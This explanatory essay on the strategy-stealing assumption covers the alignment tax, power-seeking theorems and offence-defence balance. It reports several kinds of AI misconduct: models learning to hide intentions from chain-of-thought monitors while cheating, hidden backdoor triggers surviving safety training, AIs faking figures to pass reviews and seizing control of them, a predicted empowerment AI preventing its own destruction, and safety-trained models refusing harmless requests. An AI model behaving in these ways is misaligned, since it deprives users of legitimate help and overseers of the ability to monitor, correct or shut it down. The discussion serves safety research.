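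But no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what such an agent will probably choose. Tarsney proves this for three or more outcomes. For example, with four outcomes, one situation might let the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. A second might let it raise one outcome of its choice to a one-in-two chance, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first situation, because it is certain to be happy there and has only a five-in-six chance in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second situation, because it has a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three.

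People who mostly want to avoid disaster resemble the first agent, and an AI that cares about only one thing resembles the second, so they would want different kinds of power. An undecided person may turn out to resemble either agent. As long as markets work, an AI can hold money for them and buy the right kind of power once they decide, but this gets harder if the important resources are no longer for sale.

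The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it.

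The strategy-stealing assumption requires only the first of these claims to be true of human aims. If unaligned AIs don't seek much power, people will have less to match. Thorstad's argument therefore gives us reason to worry less about unaligned AI, but leaves the case for gathering resources on people's behalf mostly intact. The bank robbery example does suggest one difficulty, since a scrupulous person will turn down some profitable strategies that an unscrupulous AI would use.

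Thorstad also criticises theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, for most goals, an agent does at least as well in a position that leaves more options open. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going in. A sensible agent would presumably notice that these states are much alike, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do.

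Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent strips a region of resources whenever it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. Thorstad replies that designers could give the region where humans live a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources in. This assumes that designers can set the weight, which is the alignment problem. If they can, the model supports strategy stealing fairly well. At least in its simplest version, where all regions are the same size, the agent can gather resources by the same methods whichever region it favours.

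### Machines that widen a person's options

Researchers have built small systems that help people without knowing their goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained an assistant to increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, and tested it with human users on a simulated remote-control task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) takes a similar approach but warns that it can conflict with what the person wants when pursuing one goal limits their ability to pursue others. For example, someone who spends their savings on a house has fewer options afterwards, even if a house is what they want.

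Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that gives extra credit for options a person can rely on. For each goal the person might have, let C be their chance of attaining it, with a discount for delay. Their power in bits is then

log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

where Heitzig and Potham favour the exponent 2 but allow others. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or one bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two further outcomes, can reach four outcomes with a chance of one half each. The squares add up to one, so this person has zero bits despite having more possible outcomes.

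The measure also gives an AI a reason to ask before acting. In one of the paper's toy models, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay brings a 1% loss. If the AI obeys at once, C is about 0.89 for the goal the person has in mind. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and the person may make a mistake while confirming.

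Some of Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are less reassuring. They expect that such an AI would usually prevent people from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. The AI might also gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. People control the influence an AI has gathered on their behalf only if the AI will hand it over to them.

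Increasing one person's control can also reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's control in small grid worlds that the user shared with a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less control than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds. People could lose influence to one another in this way without humanity's total share falling. These experiments measure how much control people have, but none includes a rival AI gathering resources for itself, so they can't show that this kind of assistant would keep up with one.

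### Thinking while the machines compete

In 2021 Christiano described aligned AI as a step towards separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation, for him, means people working out what they want, learning from each other and settling their disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI takes it over, and that people will adopt whatever ideas and machines help them win instead of the ones they would choose after careful thought.

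Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have decided what they want. They would have to pause economic development as well as fighting, since growth could put one of them ahead. Christiano doubts that people could arrange this soon. Alternatively, each could let an aligned AI compete for them while they think, and later tell it how to use the resources it has gathered. If the AIs available were unaligned, Alice's best way to compete with Bob might be to build AIs that want to compete for themselves, and these would end up competing with Alice too.

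The separation can't be complete, partly because people need to talk to one another to think well, and talking gives them chances to manipulate each other. The state of the competition also affects what they can agree on. Alice and Bob might both promise to treat the loser with respect while neither knows who will win, but once Alice knows she has won, she has much less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests that they could avoid news of the result until they have reached an agreement, though he calls his ideas here pretty weird.

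He also worries about losing competition as a check on bad thinking. In his three examples, Alice never bothers to consider what her resources are for, Bob's community reasons so poorly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will build an unaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally all three would lose ground to people who think more carefully. If capable AIs protect everybody's share, they would keep theirs and could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody really likes.

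Christiano would like people to keep some of this discipline without the harms of all-out competition. A careful person could look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorse those choices. Societies could also compete in safer ways, such as by being good places to live, or restrict what people can do until they show reasonable competence. He is unsure which of these would work, but on balance still favours the separation.

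## Measuring the cost of making AI aligned

People can let AI compete for them only if they can build an AI that acts on their behalf. Christiano gives an extreme case in which they can't. If every sufficiently intelligent AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips. People who wanted something else could not copy that strategy, however much money and computing power they had.

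More often the problem will be one of degree. Engineers may manage to build an AI that serves people, but it may take longer, cost more or be less capable than one they could have built otherwise. These disadvantages are called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

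LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned AI. If the tax is as high as possible, aligning a system makes it useless, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Between these extremes, companies and governments may be willing to accept the tax, or researchers may find ways to lower it.

### What counts as part of the tax

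The tax can take several forms, which affect people's share of influence differently:

- A one-time cost in money or delay. A company might spend six months testing a model before release and lose nothing after that.
- A lasting loss of ability. The aligned AI might make more mistakes, refuse useful work or need more computing to do the same job.
- Slower improvement. An alignment method might work well on today's models but hold back later ones.
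- The cost of aiming at something hard to measure. Engineers can train an AI to increase profits by counting the money, but they can't count how far its user is still in control.

Christiano's *Scalable AI control* illustrates slower improvement with a car that learns to drive by imitating a human expert. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, so the car learns to wait too. The delay hardly matters while machines drive badly, but once they can drive better than people, the imitator falls behind a car that learned by pursuing a quick and safe journey. Christiano would be happy with a method that made future AI 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to apply. He worries about methods that depend on insights nobody has had yet, or on extra work that is large compared with all AI research.

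In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates the difficulty of giving AI good values from disadvantages that come from the values themselves. An AI that obeys absolute moral rules because people want it to may lose to an AI without such rules, even if engineers can instil them without difficulty. Better engineering reduces only the difficulty of giving the AI its values. Refusing to help with a bioweapon therefore doesn't count toward the alignment tax if users want the AI to refuse, but refusing to answer a harmless chemistry question does.

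How low the tax has to be depends on the goal. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes "fully competitive safety", which could keep up with even extremely incautious developers, from "adequately competitive safety", which only has to be competitive enough to stop rogue AI from taking over, given the competition that actually exists. Carlsmith considers the second standard sufficient, partly because cautious developers can share their safety techniques with incautious ones. But preventing a takeover is easier than keeping 99% of all influence, so a tax low enough for Carlsmith's purposes could still be too high for the strategy-stealing assumption to hold.

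### Converting lost ability into lost share

To measure the tax on a particular AI, someone would need to do the following:

1. Choose the unaligned benchmark. This should be the best AI that the same developers could have built if they hadn't cared what it was trying to do.
2. Match the computing budgets. If alignment used extra computing, the benchmark should get the same amount to spend on becoming more capable.
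3. Compare the two on tasks that gain influence, such as running a business, doing research or protecting computers from attack.
4. Convert the gap into a loss of share.

Suppose an unaligned AI reinvests everything it earns and its resources grow by 33% a year. An aligned AI with the same resources earns about 9% less, so its users' resources grow by 30% a year. If humans start with 99% of all resources and the unaligned AI has 1%, humans hold 97% after fifty years and 91% after a hundred, and the two shares become equal after about 200 years. If the aligned AI earned only 1% less, this would take about 1,850 years.

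Ability is harder to convert than earnings. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) suggests three ways to measure the effort that alignment takes: the number of failures a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to bring failures below a target, and the ability lost in doing so. Canale proposes measuring lost ability in training compute. If an aligned model performs like an unaligned one trained with 10% less compute, the alignment tax is 10% of the training compute. Someone would still have to estimate how much less such a model earns.

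How soon a growth gap outweighs a one-time cost depends on the size of each. If a one-time cost divides the ratio of human to AI resources by L, and AI and human resources grow each year by factors a and h, the gap takes

ln L / ln(a/h)

years to do the same damage. At 33% against 30%, losing half of everything is as bad as thirty years of the gap. Standing still for one year is as bad as twelve and a half. The one-time cost therefore matters more if researchers can close the gap sooner than that.

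Delay also does more harm when rivals are growing faster. If humans' resources stop growing for six months, the ratio of human to AI resources falls by 13% if the AI's resources grow by 33% a year, but by 42% if they triple every year. A short delay could matter even more if the rival used it to take something that humans could never regain.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

The first studies of training with human feedback found a loss of ability, or "alignment tax", that seemed to shrink as models grew. Canale recounts that this training made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, though mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the loss. In other early experiments, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost ability, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion improved.

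Newer models reason at length before they answer, and safety training can interfere with this. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer answers. One set of answers included long reasoning, and another had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

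| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the refusals made the model much safer but lowered its accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. The training took about ten minutes on eight advanced chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was a lasting loss of ability. Another model of the same size lost only one percentage point on a science test after training on the examples with long reasoning, perhaps because a related model had written them. But those examples also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 51% to 42%.

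Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. More recent results are better. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step, they calculated one adjustment to the parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and one that would improve reasoning, g_r. When the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product g_s · g_r was negative, they replaced the safety adjustment with

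g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

which removes the part that would make reasoning worse. The method protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

In a model with 14 billion parameters, the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 73.35 to 73.84, while the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3. In a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The alignment tax is close to zero if judged by these scores alone.

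The real tax may be higher, for two reasons. First, the training included mathematics and coding exercises, but the comparison is with the original model, which had no such practice. An unaligned model that spent the same computing entirely on reasoning might have improved more. Second, the safer models refused more harmless requests. On tests for excessive caution, a model with 7 billion parameters refused 5% of harmless requests before safety training and 48% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22%. The ability scores published for this model appear to belong to the version that refused 48%, since the safety scores match.

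Researchers disagree on how to record an improvement in general performance after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the general score before safety training minus the score after, so a model that improves has a negative tax. Sun and colleagues set the tax to zero in that case, so their measure can never show a benefit.

Other methods change an earlier stage of training or protect parts of the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial texts to a model's pretraining data has only a marginal effect on general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an approach that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness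 together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

All these experiments have limited bearing on influence, because passing exams is very different from running a company. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests may also measure the wrong kind of safety. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, points out that such tests ignore whether an AI acting for someone stays within the authority it has been given. Staying within that authority is essential for an AI that manages its user's resources.

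There is even less evidence on slower improvement. Canale reanalysed data on how much computing it takes to protect simple text classifiers from attack. Each tenfold increase in scale required about four times as much computing for defence, so defence's share of the computing budget shrank. In a separate pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, but the result for flattery was inconclusive. Canale makes no claim about whether the most advanced models are becoming easier or harder to align.

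### Keeping an AI's reasoning readable

Developers can look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. For this to work, the reasoning has to be legible enough for a person to follow and complete enough to contain whatever led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) turns these two requirements into a test. An unaligned AI working for itself doesn't need to meet either requirement, so it could think in whatever shorthand is most efficient.

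One disadvantage of making AI aligned is that developers have to forgo some kinds of training. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning at first made it more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The paper proposed that developers accept a "monitorability tax" by not training strongly on the reasoning itself, and OpenAI now aims to follow this policy.

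A second cost is computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models whose initial training budgets differed by up to a hundredfold. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. In exchange, the developer pays for more computing each time the model runs and accepts slightly less ability. The researchers trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would wait.

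Developers can also save money by training models to reason more briefly, which tends to make the reasoning less complete. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this to a model with 120 billion parameters, and the average readability of its reasoning on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's answer easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the savings in length. It worked less well on competition mathematics, recovering 24% and keeping 73%. The readability scores depend on the judgement of another AI, which assigned them.

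Ordinary training may not make a model's reasoning much harder to read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's results, tracks two of the company's large training runs. Readability rose early and then mostly held steady, although it dropped considerably in the middle of one run. The paper also warns that penalising length encourages a model to leave out whatever it doesn't need for its answer. The cost of readable reasoning could therefore rise if competition forces developers to economise.

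### Goals that are hard to check

Carlsmith mentions the common worry that clicks are easier to optimise for than goodness because people can count clicks. A direct test would train two copies of a model using the same amount of compute, one for an easily checked goal and one for a vague goal, and have careful judges assess how well each had learned what its trainers meant. The available experiments are less direct and show that models learn what the grader checks.

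Sun and colleagues trained some comparison models with a single score for whether a response was safe. In one 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of safe final answers from 85% to 98%, but the share of cases in which the reasoning also passed a safety test fell from 38% to 12%. With a different training algorithm and the same kind of score, the latter share was 41%. When the researchers instead scored four aspects of each response separately, including whether the reasoning assessed the danger, it reached 76%. Breaking a vague goal into parts that a grader can check seems to help, though the method did well partly because its training rewarded something close to what the test measures.

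Theoretical work suggests that some vague goals are unachievable. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers from AAAI 2026. The first proves that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable, and that in large environments, an AI with limited abilities will inevitably find ways to earn reward without doing what its designers intended. The second proves that a form of corrigibility avoids the main obstacle. The second result is encouraging for Christiano's plan, which doesn't require an AI to know everything its user values.

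The plan requires the AI to keep its user in control, which is harder to measure than how much money the AI has made. The tax on hard-to-measure goals therefore applies mainly to this requirement.

### How far tests can show alignment

A measured alignment tax means little unless the aligned model really is aligned. A model that only appeared to serve people might have lost no ability, in which case a comparison of scores would show a tax of zero.

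Canale distinguishes observed alignment, which the usual tests measure, from true alignment, which would account for every failure. Developers can train a model until it passes the usual tests and still leave other failures untouched. In Canale's pilot, models learned a hidden harmful response to a trigger. Trainers could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples if they knew the trigger, but otherwise it remained after safety training in four of the five model sizes.

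Commercial models also score better on the safety of their answers than on the safety of their reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, gave safe answers to 99% of harmful questions, but its reasoning passed the safety test in only 49% of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95% and 40%. A safe answer that follows poor reasoning gives less reason to expect safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations than one that follows sound reasoning.

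OpenAI found the reasoning of most leading models in late 2025 fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. It also warned that its test scenarios may be unrealistic, that models may recognise they are being tested, and that as models misbehave less often, each test offers fewer chances to check whether monitoring works. Good results therefore show that a model behaves well in situations its testers thought of. The strategy-stealing assumption also requires the model to behave well when it controls a large part of the economy, which nobody can test in advance.

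### Whether customers will pay for alignment

The alignment tax could be negative. A business has little use for an AI that ignores instructions or invents results. Developers who solve these problems can charge more and attract more investment, so aligned AI might grow faster than unaligned AI. Early models trained with human feedback offer some support for this, since the training that made them follow people's wishes also made them more useful.

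Christiano gave a reason for doubt in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP. He imagined an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of valuable work, and so can a badly aligned AI. If the AI fakes some figures to pass a weekly review, its employer can start judging its work over a month, so that faking no longer improves its reviews. Each repair deals with the failures people have noticed, but the AI still cares only about its reviews. The danger is that many such AIs eventually find a way to take permanent control of the reviews.

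Filan asked why people would rely on a fix that so predictably leaves this danger in place. Christiano replied that relying on it may not look silly at the time, because the AI will have behaved well for as long as anyone has watched it. People who are worried may also have no clear alternative except to use less AI, and they will expect someone less careful to take their place if they do.

Customers therefore reward alignment only where they can see the difference. An unaligned AI that serves them well while it waits for an opportunity can charge the same prices as an aligned one, and it keeps any advantage it gained from skipping the alignment work that customers can't see.

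## Attack, defence and threats of destruction

An AI may be as good as any rival at making money and still fail its users if the rival attacks them. Taylor's theorem does not cover such attacks, because its players can hurt one another only by taking a larger share of a fixed total. In reality, one party can destroy what the others own, or kill them. Christiano's list includes three failures of this kind. An AI may not need the things people need to stay alive, reckless agents can take risks that careful ones refuse, and a small party can threaten to destroy what everyone wants.

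### What humans and machines need to survive

People need air, food and the ecosystems that supply them, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does not. It could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck those ecosystems, and people could not threaten it in the same way. People also have to survive to decide how to use their resources, and an attacker who can manipulate them doesn't need to kill them.

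Christiano points out that AI may also have weaknesses that people lack. People lived without computers for nearly all of history, but AI needs electricity and chips, which depend on complicated infrastructure. However, a general power cut would also stop the aligned AI that people rely on, while a plague would harm people but not the rival AI. The rival's need for infrastructure therefore helps people mainly if they can cut off its supplies and keep their own. This gets harder as robots take over mining, building and repairs.

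Humans would lose little influence by protecting people if they had to pay for the protection only once. If humans in the 99-to-1 world spent a tenth of everything they own on shelters, food stores and air filters, their share would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. If they had to pay every year, the loss would compound, as it does with a lasting alignment tax.

As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them. Christiano thinks this would work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. He considers such a world very unlikely.

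### Risks that careful people refuse

An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use profitable methods that are too dangerous for anyone else. Finnveden observed that small groups also have less reason to help prevent a catastrophe, because they benefit just as much from the precautions that large groups take.

Suppose a technology would double its user's resources but might destroy everything. A party that has 1% of all resources and cares only about its expected share should use the technology if the risk is below 49.5%, because success would raise its share to 2 parts in 101, or 1.98%. A party with 99% and the same goal should refuse any risk above 0.5%, because success would raise its share only to 99.5%.

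The argument for the strategy-stealing assumption divides humans into 99 groups that each copy the AI, which would be disastrous here. If all hundred parties took a separate 1% risk of destroying everything, the world would have only a 37% chance of surviving. Humans would keep their share of resources, but the expected total would shrink by almost two thirds. They would do better to let the AI double its resources alone, which would reduce their share by about one percentage point and expose them to only the AI's 1% risk. They can't let this happen many times, however, because an AI that keeps doubling its resources soon overtakes them.

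Christiano doesn't consider recklessness a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people would try to cause extinction than would risk it, but he thinks the difference is too small to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology and could change. Dai points out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI with that goal. Christiano agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. They need to succeed only once and have no use for influence afterwards, so nobody can stop them just by keeping up with them.

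### A threat from 1% of the world

A party can also gain by merely threatening destruction. In Christiano's example, a party with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless the holders of the other 99% agree to an even split. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because it would have to risk its own 99% to gain at most 1%.

Let p be the probability that the minority would carry out its threat if the majority refused, and q the probability that the attempt would succeed. Refusing then costs the majority 99 × p × q points on average. Conceding reduces its share from 99% to 50%, which costs 49 points. Conceding therefore pays only if

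p × q > 49/99, or about 0.49

The minority must be both determined and capable. If p and q are each 0.7, their product is 0.49 and the choice is almost even. The table below shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | p | q | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined minority, weak defences | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80 | 49 | Concede |
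| Better defences halve q | 0.9 | 0.45 | 40 | 49 | Refuse |
| The minority is less determined | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | 49 | Refuse |
| Conceding leads to a second demand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80 | 74 | Concede |
| A commitment to refuse prevents half of all threats | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 | 49 | Refuse |

Defences lower q, and they work even if nobody knows how determined the minority is.

A reputation for refusing matters because a majority that concedes once can expect more demands. If a second demand would halve its share again, from 50% to 25%, the majority would lose 74 points in total by conceding, and conceding would be better than refusing only if p × q exceeds 0.75. But reputation alone may not prevent the threat, because the minority could gain 49 points and can lose only one. Even if a refusal would certainly end in everyone's destruction, the minority gains on average by making the threat whenever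 the chance of a concession is above 2%.

The majority might also commit itself in advance, for example by giving up the power to hand over resources under threat. If p and q are both 0.9, committing is better than conceding as long as it prevents at least 39% of threats. But the minority can also commit, perhaps by building a device that carries out the threat automatically. If both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, the threat leads to destruction that neither wanted.

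These calculations include only influence. Most people would consider extinction much worse than losing all their influence, and if they consider it twice as bad, conceding is the better choice once p × q exceeds about 0.25. They would also have to estimate p and q while their opponent has a strong incentive to exaggerate both. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but says it could be a big deal.

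### A hidden group that strikes first

A threat gives people a chance to respond, which a surprise attack might not. One commenter on Christiano's post described a rogue group that stays hidden and then kills nearly everyone in a single strike. The commenter thought current technology favours attackers so heavily that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would probably succeed, but did not explain how they reached that figure. Humanity could prevent the strike by destroying the group first, but only if it knew the group existed.

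Another commenter replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is about which strategies exist, so it doesn't require people to wait for an attack and then copy it. Another reply was that Christiano had covered such cases under human fragility, recklessness and people's other preferences. The first commenter was not satisfied, and thought Christiano should have said at the start of the post that it applies only where neither side can eliminate the other.

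The reply about existing strategies is correct but offers little comfort, because people cannot use the equally good strategy for gaining power to get what they want. If a group with 0.25% of the world's resources can wipe out everyone else, so can each of 399 human groups of the same size. By symmetry, one of the human groups would win 99.75% of the time, but it would win by killing nearly all other humans, which would hardly preserve human influence.

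People would have to make such attacks easier to detect or survive. If preparations take two years and defenders have a 10% chance of discovering them each month, only 8% of plots stay hidden to the end.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed why doubling both sides' spending often changes the result. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go around it. Doubling the wall's length closes the border, which makes the wall far more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

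Their model of cyberattacks follows the same logic. A system has N flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, the expected number that only the attackers know about is

A × (N − D) / N

These flaws are called zero days, and attackers can use them because no defender has repaired them. For a system with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives the following results.

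| Flaws that defenders find | Zero days for attackers with equal effort | Zero days for attackers with 1/99 of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 89 | 0.9 |
| 495 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 891 | 97 | 1.0 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.1 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attackers, since the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further effort helps them instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. If defenders have 99 times the attackers' resources and have found 891 of 1,000 flaws, the attackers can still expect to have about one zero day, a flaw the defenders haven't found. Since one may be enough to get in, the defenders' much greater resources protect them only when they have found nearly all the flaws.

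In the model, nobody adds new flaws and each side finds flaws at random. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to have a decisive advantage if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them. They expected a similar pattern in ground invasions and perhaps in defence against swarms of drones, but probably not in missile defence.

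Speed may matter more than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a 2025 paper, models an attacker who must get past several defences before anyone notices. It finds that a small change in the relative speed of detection can offset a very large change in the number of attacks. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each of ten defences, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the chance at each defence falls to 40%, about one in 9,500 does. Defenders can also slow attackers by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

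Preparing for conflict uses up resources even if neither side gains ground. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage makes war more likely but also shorter and less damaging. This last result is little help to people facing an AI, because a short war could still kill them all.

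### Cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity offers the best current evidence, because attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. Researchers and software companies disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

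In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice defenders also have to fix it, so D should count only the flaws they have repaired. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so counts of discoveries can't show whether defenders have passed the point where more searching by both sides helps the defenders.

The security firm VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But the number of exploited flaws is rising. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of two thirds in the monthly rate. Its researchers attributed the rise mainly to attackers exploiting serious flaws more quickly, rather than to a surge in new zero days. AI also helps attackers study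 published patches, so users who are slow to install them remain at risk.

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' AI agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. The NCSC believed that ordinary good practice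 could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Defenders also have trouble using AI the way attackers do. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarised an explanation given in September by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't. A defender's AI lacks that feedback and works on live systems, where a mistaken repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each action and take responsibility for it.

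This is a clear case in which one side cannot copy the other's methods, because one is attacking and the other is defending. The difficulty comes from defending rather than from being human, so an unaligned AI would also face it when protecting its own computers. It would suffer less only because a party with 1% of the world's resources has less to protect.

Most of this evidence concerns people who attack with AI, so it is less informative about AIs that attack on their own account. Martin also reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of a further jump in ability after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security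 Institute.

Defenders' total resources can also be misleading, because they are spread across organisations of very different strength. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that heavy investment favours defence only if companies actually make that investment. A bank's excellent security does not protect a small hospital that has none. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to decide which side has the overall advantage, since the practical aim is to improve defence either way.

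### Biological defence

Biological attacks are more worrying because they directly exploit human fragility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report warns that AI developed for defence can also help attackers, so funders have to consider both uses before supporting it.

Having the better AI may not be enough to protect people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts the structure of proteins. Even a very capable one might struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI had helped design. A lead also disappears if AI reaches the limit of possible improvement in some field. Safety then depends on whether that field favours attack or defence.

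Clean indoor air, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks can protect people from many diseases, including unknown ones, without a cure. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders may be able to cover the limited number of ways a disease can reach people, even though they could never prepare for every possible disease. Much of the cost would come at the start, and a one-time cost does little to reduce a large share of resources, but the equipment has to be in place before an attack.

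### Conflict in space

The balance could be different again if humans and AIs spread to other stars. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?* gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage there in most respects, and so estimated that unrestricted competition with locust-like values, which prize growth and consumption for their own sake, would lose about 20% of the future's value. This is at best a rough guide, because it assumes that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage and nothing is lost if they don't.

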